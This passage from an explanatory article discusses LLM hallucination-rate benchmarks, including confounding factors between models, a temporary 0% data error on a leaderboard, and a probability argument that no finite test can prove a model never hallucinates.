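OpenAI changed only one thing about each model when it switched browsing on and off, so search is the likely cause of the difference. Models from two companies, or two generations from one company, differ in many ways. One model may be larger, have better training data or use more computation when it answers, or its developers may have rewarded it for abstaining. Companies rarely publish enough detail for outsiders to tell which of these differences mattered.

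Artificial Analysis removes some of the differences by testing every model on this benchmark with consistent prompts and no tools. It can't remove differences in size or training. Temperature also varies, because reasoning models have a different default from other models and Artificial Analysis uses the developer's recommended temperature when there is one.

Some leaderboard entries may not represent a single model. Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard lists Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so the score may include answers from both. A low hallucination rate could then come from how the two models work together.

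Artificial Analysis suggested that Grok 4's high accuracy might come from its size, which Elon Musk had said was 3 trillion parameters. GPT-5 got about as many questions right, but its size isn't public. Grok 4's hallucination rate was 17 points lower than GPT-5's, and nobody outside the two companies can say how much of that gap comes from size, data or what each company rewarded in training.

The Gemini 3 and Astra results therefore fit the argument that scoring affects guessing, but they don't prove it. Either a change in rewards or a better internal signal of uncertainty could have led the models to abstain more without losing accuracy. The experiments that changed only the reward are much stronger evidence about the cause.

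### Reports of a zero rate

In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed hallucination rates of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus on its leaderboard, probably because of a mistake in the data. A model with no wrong answers has a net score equal to its accuracy, so Claude 4.1 Opus, with a score of 4.8, would have answered only about 5% of the questions correctly. Yet it was the best model of November 2025, and Artificial Analysis had originally listed its hallucination rate as 48%. The zeros were gone from the leaderboard by April.

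A much smaller model, with about one billion parameters, later came close. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had a rate of 1% on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard. A model that small can store relatively few expert facts, so its low rate may reflect general caution rather than an ability to tell which questions it can answer correctly.

No leading model has truly reached a hallucination rate of zero, which fits Awadallah's prediction that hallucination will never go away. This is also what we would expect from OpenAI's account, because developers who want a useful chatbot have reason to let it answer when it isn't completely certain.

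Nor could a test establish that a model never hallucinates. If a model has a 0.1% chance of error on each question, it still has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 questions without one:

(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A model with a perfect score on *AA-Omniscience v1.1* could therefore still give a false answer to about one in every thousand similar questions, and the score would guarantee nothing about other kinds of question.
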